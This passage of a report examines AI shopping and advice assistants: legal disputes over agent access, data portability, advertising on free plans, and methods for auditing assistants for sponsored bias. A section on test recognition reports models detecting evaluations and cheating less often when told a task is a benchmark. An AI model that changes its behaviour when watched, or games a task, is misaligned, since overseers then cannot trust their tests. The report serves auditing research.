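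The legal argument concerned an anti-hacking law that punishes accessing a computer without permission. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the customer's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to click. The court concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, with the agent as a tool. The digital-rights group EFF, which had made this argument to the court, called the decision legally and technically right. A court might rule differently on an agent that visits shops from its operator's servers.

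MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. But the ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit any agent, and Amazon can still set terms of service and block agents by technical means. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, Meta's new agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it.

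Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. It is reasonable for Amazon to want Muse to identify itself, because a shop needs to tell a customer's agent from a thief with a stolen password. Amazon also wants shops to decide whether to take part, as restaurants do with delivery apps. This second demand is harder to accept from a shop that sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant, because the shops that stand to lose the most from comparison would be the first to refuse.

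Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages. That may be why some customers want an agent, given how strongly a shop's top row and badges influenced purchases in the mock-shop experiment. An agent should at least tell its user which shops it couldn't search.

### Defaults and history

Many people use the assistant that came with their phone or the summary at the top of a search page without ever choosing one. Companies pay heavily for these positions. Google spent $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and in 2024 a US judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. The judge's 2025 remedy banned exclusive deals, including for Gemini, but allowed Google to keep paying for placement.

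Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) tested why people stay with Google. Asking users to choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only about 1 percentage point. When the researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third of them wanted to continue afterwards. So the fact that people stay with a default is weak evidence that it is the best option. But these users could judge search results for themselves. They would learn much less from two weeks with a different medical adviser, because medical advice is harder to judge.

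An assistant also becomes harder to leave as it learns about its user. Suppose someone has spent two years telling it about their medicines, debts and children, and repeating this to a rival would take three hours of their time, which they value at $20 an hour. Even if they could measure the quality of advice perfectly, they wouldn't switch until the rival was worth $60 more to them.

### Making it easier to leave

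Portable data would reduce that $60. European law already lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company in a form that another company can use, although this generally doesn't cover what the company has inferred about them. But a fraudulent assistant could then collect someone's medical and financial history with one click, so users should be able to move part of their history, such as a list of medicines, without the rest. Portability is still worth having because it makes leaving easier, but it doesn't show users which assistant to switch to.

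Another proposal would let users keep their assistant but choose who supplies its recommendations, much as a phone user can choose a search engine. Someone might pick a consumer organisation for washing machines and a patients' charity for hearing aids. An organisation with a good reputation could then compete without building its own AI model. However, users would be choosing a recommender whose advice they can't judge, and Allcott's choice screen suggests that most would keep the default, so the option would mainly help people who already know whom they trust.

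A right of access for users' agents, like the one in the AI AGENT Act, would stop shops from blocking comparison. The serious objection is that agents could free-ride. If they read Amazon's reviews and then buy elsewhere, Amazon has less reason to pay for collecting and checking reviews. This doesn't justify blocking an agent when a customer wants to place an order or look up an old one, so the right could cover those tasks first. Shops could charge a regulated fee for heavier use, provided that their own agents paid it too.

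### Who is left with the free version?

Subscriptions remove the need for advertising more directly than any of these measures, but some paid plans still carry ads. ChatGPT's Go plan, which carries ads, cost $8 a month when OpenAI launched it in the United States in January 2026. The cheapest plan without ads cost $20 a month, or $144 more a year.

If the people who care most about good advice move to paid plans, the free plans lose the users most likely to complain. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in 1970. In one of his examples, the most demanding parents leave a school, and those who remain have less influence. The people left on free plans would mostly have little money, which makes them better customers for a payday lender than for an airline's business class.

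A publicly funded assistant could give poorer people an alternative. Britain already offers free guidance on money and pensions through MoneyHelper, a public service funded by levies on the financial industry. If each answer cost two cents, answering 100 questions a year for each of 10 million people would cost $20 million a year, plus the staff to build and check the system. But the government is a party to many of the disputes that poorer people ask about. Someone who has lost a disability benefit needs an assistant that will recommend an appeal against the same government that funds the assistant. An independent board and a levy fixed by law would help, though ministers could still appoint board members who favor the government.

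People on free plans need protection even before a public assistant is available. Operators could sell ads beside recipes and holiday plans but not beside questions about debt, illness or benefits. They could also promise free users the same recommendations on these subjects as subscribers get, even if the free plan is slower or limits the number of questions.

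## How can outsiders test an AI adviser?

An operator that promises free users the same recommendations as subscribers may not keep that promise, and no single user could tell. An outsider can check by asking the same questions from a free account and a paid one and comparing the answers. Economists have tested dentists in a similar way by sending them undercover patients, but testing an AI assistant costs much less.

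### Designing the test

Suppose a consumer group suspects that an assistant steers borrowers towards a lender that pays its operator. The group first needs requests written the way real borrowers write, with spelling mistakes, no stated income and details such as a broken boiler. People who work with borrowers can help write them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a test of six AI models' answers to American voters. The researchers consulted current and former election officials about what voters ask.

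The group also has to define good advice before it reads any answers. For a loan, this could be the cheapest offer the borrower qualifies for. De la Fuente and colleagues used official sources to write a full answer to each question about voting procedures. Of the English answers to these questions, 6% were wrong, 12% were wrong or outdated, and 29% were wrong, outdated or incomplete. A group that chose its definition after seeing those figures could pick the one that gave the most striking result. States United's *AI and Elections* instead measured whether AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website, and found that they did so inconsistently.

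Health and pension advice is harder to test because competent experts disagree. A panel of doctors can list the acceptable treatments for each case in advance, but an assistant can still be biased toward some of them. In the Mount Sinai study, the drug ads mostly produced this kind of bias. Testers have to vary the request and compare how often the assistant picks each acceptable option.

Outsiders should change one thing at a time. Maier and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with every combination of three commission rates and four levels of wealth, so they could tell that it responded to users' wealth far more than to the commission. If they had compared only the poorest users at the lowest commission, where 15% of recommendations were sponsored, with the richest users at the highest, where 90% were, they might have attributed the difference to the commission.

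Outsiders can test a real assistant by changing the borrower's stated income, the type of account or the language, though they can't change the commission behind its recommendations. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked their questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%.

An assistant may answer the same question differently each time, so testers need to repeat each question in fresh conversations. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each model each question only once per language, and they treat the differences between models as indicative rather than conclusive. GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 (89% to 64%) is too large to be due to this random variation, but Grok 4.3's lead over Sonnet (66% to 64%) could easily be.

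Graders shouldn't know which assistant or which version of the request produced an answer, since people who expect bias tend to find it. In the election test, a language model first flagged possible errors, then seven analysts graded the answers and independently reviewed a sample of 300. Graders who see such flags may miss the errors the model missed, so at least some answers should be graded without the flags.

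The group should then publish its requests, the answers and the grading rules, so that the operator and other researchers can challenge them. It makes sense to keep some requests secret for the next round, because an operator could correct only the answers to the published ones.

Outsiders need to repeat their tests because assistants change. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* describes a study in which Google's AI changed how it handled election questions between two rounds of testing. In Maier and colleagues' test, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, whereas the original study's estimates implied about 71%. Maier and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model but kept its name.

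### How many answers are enough?

The number of trials depends mostly on how large the bias is. In the book experiment, a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Suppose a tester compares two groups of equal size, one without sponsorship, where the rate is 20%, and one with it, where the rate is higher. By convention, the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real difference (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). The number of trials needed in each group is then

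n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

If sponsorship raises the rate to 61.2%, the numerator is about 3.6 and the denominator is 0.412², or 0.17, so the tester needs 22 trials per group. If it raises the rate to only 26.8%, the numerator is about 2.8 but the denominator shrinks to 0.068², or 0.0046, so the tester needs about 610 per group. The table applies the formula to these and other rates.

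| Rate rises from 20% to | Version of the book experiment with that rate | Trials needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 61.2% | Assistant told to persuade | 22 |
| 40.7% | Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 77 |
| 26.8% | Assistant, sponsored books first | 610 |
| 22.4% | Search page, sponsored books first | 4,550 |
| 21% | None | 25,600 |

Subtle bias takes many trials to prove, because halving the bias roughly quadruples the number needed. It can still be very profitable for the operator. Steering one borrower in a hundred to the wrong loan would affect 100,000 people over 10 million requests.

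The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful with results that are not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues had about 400 people in each version of the book experiment. They would have needed about 1,500 in each to distinguish the 22.4% for search from the 26.8% for conversation, so the experiment can't rule out that conversation helps sponsors a little even when the assistant doesn't try to sell.

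Salvi and colleagues knew the 20% baseline without measuring it, because their own software chose the sponsored books at random. A tester who knows the baseline exactly can detect a rate of 26.8% with a single group of about 290. Outsiders testing a real assistant usually have to measure the baseline too.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Asking one question 610 times shows little beyond how the assistant handles that question. If a tester asks 61 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 610 answers carry only as much information as 111 independent ones. Putting the same questions to both groups helps, because a question that naturally favours one lender then does so in both groups.

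Testers who look for bias in many places are likely to find some apparent bias by chance. If they test 20 unrelated products and the adviser has no bias, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level. Testers can guard against this by naming the main comparison in advance or by requiring stronger evidence from each one.

### Faults that produce convincing numbers

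Maier and colleagues tried to repeat the flight test from its published description, but their first attempt had three faults that gave no obvious sign of trouble. One was a limit of 64 tokens (word fragments) on the language model that graded the replies. Models that reason before they answer used all 64 tokens for reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every reply as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original study implied roughly 65%.

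In the second fault, several of the tested models put their answers in a field intended for reasoning. The software read only the usual field, which was empty, and stored a blank reply. As a result, those models seemed to mention the sponsored flight less often than they actually did.

The third fault let the grading model read the tested models' private reasoning, which repeated the phrase "Sponsoring Partners" from their instructions. The grader counted this as telling the user about the sponsorship, so it marked 3% of replies as concealing it, compared with about 96% in the original study.

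Each fault moved a rate by tens of percentage points, and Maier and colleagues noticed only because their results differed from published ones. The first team to test something has no published results to compare against. Maier and colleagues add that someone could make these mistakes without any bug in the code, but software that treats an empty reply as a verdict does have a bug. Testers can guard against such faults by giving the grader a few dozen replies with known answers, including some that are blatantly biased and some that are empty, and checking how it grades them.

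Even a grader that works properly is more reliable on some questions than on others. Three grading models gave similar figures, between 42 and 47%, for how many replies mentioned the sponsored flight. Their figures for how many of the same replies concealed the sponsorship were 33%, 34% and 5%. Testers get more reliable results when they ask about something a grader can point to, such as a price or an airline's name.

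### Testing the wrong version

Most large tests use the developer interface, which lets a program send questions directly to the model. At two cents an answer, 1,220 answers cost about $24. Typing the same questions into a consumer app would take 61 hours at three minutes each. But the app may have instructions, filters and safeguards that the developer interface lacks.

A test of seven chatbots, conducted for a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good, caused a dispute before the 2026 midterm elections. In November, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported that 14% of the chatbots' October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that the rate for Claude was one in three. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results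 on the web interface.

That is the right kind of reply, but its strength depends on how many answers the nonprofit collected there. With 100 answers and an error rate of a third, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. That is small enough to distinguish Claude's rate from ChatGPT's one in ten, but not from Microsoft Copilot's one in four.

Meta made a similar objection in 2024, when it called an analysis of its Llama 2 model "meaningless" because the public would not use that model to ask about elections. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* defends the method by pointing out that voters may unknowingly use these models through apps that other companies build on them. The developer interface is a reasonable place to test what a travel company's assistant might do, but it is a poor substitute for the app on a voter's phone, at least until someone has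 compared the two.

De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test, which used developer interfaces for five of the six models. Meta offered no comparable interface, so they typed the questions for Meta's model by hand and warn against comparing its results directly with the others.

### When the assistant recognises a test

Firms that recognise an inspection can behave well until it ends. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and to use their full pollution controls only during it. The deception came to light after researchers measured the exhaust on the road. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Uber had identified officials who posed as passengers to investigate it and shown them a version of its app with cars that didn't exist.

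An operator could treat testers the same way, for instance by giving its best advice to any new account that asks about loans forty times in a day. A language model may also recognise a test on its own. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended).

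A model's ability to recognise a test spoils the test only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, both in tests at OpenAI and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

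One newer model seems to change its behaviour in response to a smaller hint that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to elicit cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the task began with a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

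None of these experiments involved product recommendations. Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that when testing an assistant's loan advice, hiding the purpose of the test may matter more than hiding that it is a test. A tester could ask about borrowing money to fix a broken boiler instead of requesting "an unbiased comparison of lenders", which makes the purpose obvious. The operator would also find it harder to pick out test accounts that had an ordinary history and asked a mixture of questions.

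### What questions can't reveal

Outsiders who question an assistant can discover that it favours a lender, but they can rarely tell whether the cause is capture, manipulation or honest error. As Salvi and colleagues point out, such systems are difficult to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

An auditor who could read the assistant's instructions would immediately see any order to favour a lender. Finding no such order would prove less, because an operator could also train the preference into the model. Payment records would help in that case, since they show which lenders pay, how much and from what date. The auditor could then check whether the recommendations changed when the payments began.

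Most outside tests miss recommendations that depend on a user's history. De la Fuente and colleagues, like most testers, sent all their questions without any account history so that one question wouldn't affect the next. An assistant that recommended payday loans only to people who had spent months telling it about their debts would pass such a test every time. Testers can invent a history for an account, but they have to guess which details affect the recommendations.

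An auditor with access to logs of real conversations could measure how often users receive biased advice and whether they follow it. Suppose an assistant gives biased advice to one borrower in a thousand. A tester who sends 610 independent requests has a 54% chance of seeing no cases, while the operator's logs might contain thousands. Because the logs also include details of people's illnesses and debts, the auditor should search them on the operator's own computers and take away only totals. Users could donate their conversations instead, but people who volunteer are unlikely to be typical, and few would share their most embarrassing conversations.

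### Voluntary access

An operator can invite testers in. The UK AI Security Institute's results for Opus 4.6 appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. OpenAI went further by publishing Hsu and Arnesen's study, which compared the tests with real use, because only someone with records of that use could have made the comparison. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, expects more capable models to become better at concealing that they have recognised a test. If so, questioning alone will provide weaker evidence, and this kind of access will matter more.

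An operator that grants access voluntarily can choose who tests its adviser and what they test, and can end the arrangement. An operator secretly paid by lenders could welcome researchers who study cyberattacks and decline to answer those who ask about loans. Voluntary access therefore works best for finding problems that the operator wants to find.

### Legal access under the Digital Services Act

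The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data even when the operator doesn't want to share it. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the decision to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives January 2027 as the deadline for OpenAI to comply.

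Under the act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a very large service's internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, and an operator would probably do so if researchers asked for its assistant's instructions.

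The research has to concern "systemic risks" in the EU, so it can cover biased recommendations only if they pose such a risk. The act doesn't prohibit biased recommendations as such, but the risks it lists include harm to public health and to fundamental rights, among which it names consumer protection. Large-scale steering towards bad loans or unsuitable medicines should qualify, while a slight preference for one brand of kettle probably would not.

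The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) explains that OpenAI will have to assess and mitigate the same risks, and that an independent auditor has to review its compliance every year. The company hires and pays that auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. The audit also concerns how the company manages its risks, so an auditor could approve a well-written assessment of commercial bias without ever asking the assistant about a loan.

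Testers may get more help from a less prominent rule that requires very large services that show ads to publish a searchable register of them, including who paid for each ad and when it ran. A consumer group could use those dates to compare an assistant's answers before and after a campaign begins, without any special access. This would detect only the influence of declared advertising, since a secret commission would presumably be missing from the register.

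These rules don't cover an insurance assistant with two million users, even if it runs on the same model as ChatGPT. The company behind it may have a stronger reason to bias the advice, because it earns its money from the policies.

### The Illinois audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York already required transparency and reporting, but not annual third-party audits. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

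The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audits to one section, which concerns catastrophic risk, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents them as audits of compliance with the whole act. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

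Biased recommendations don't fit this definition. If each borrower lost $428, as in the earlier loan example, an assistant would have to mislead about 2.3 million people to cause $1 billion in losses, and millions of separate loans are hardly a single incident. An assistant that favours a lender on its operator's instructions isn't evading control either. The audit also covers only the developer, so it wouldn't examine a travel company that builds a biased booking assistant on the developer's model.

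The access rules are still a useful model for a law about advice. The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit section doesn't require anyone to recheck the auditor's work.

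The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. It also sends the redacted report to the state. These restrictions are easier to justify for instructions on making a weapon than for a list of lenders that pay commission. Under the current act, an auditor would probably have no right to see that list, because it isn't necessary for judging catastrophic risk.
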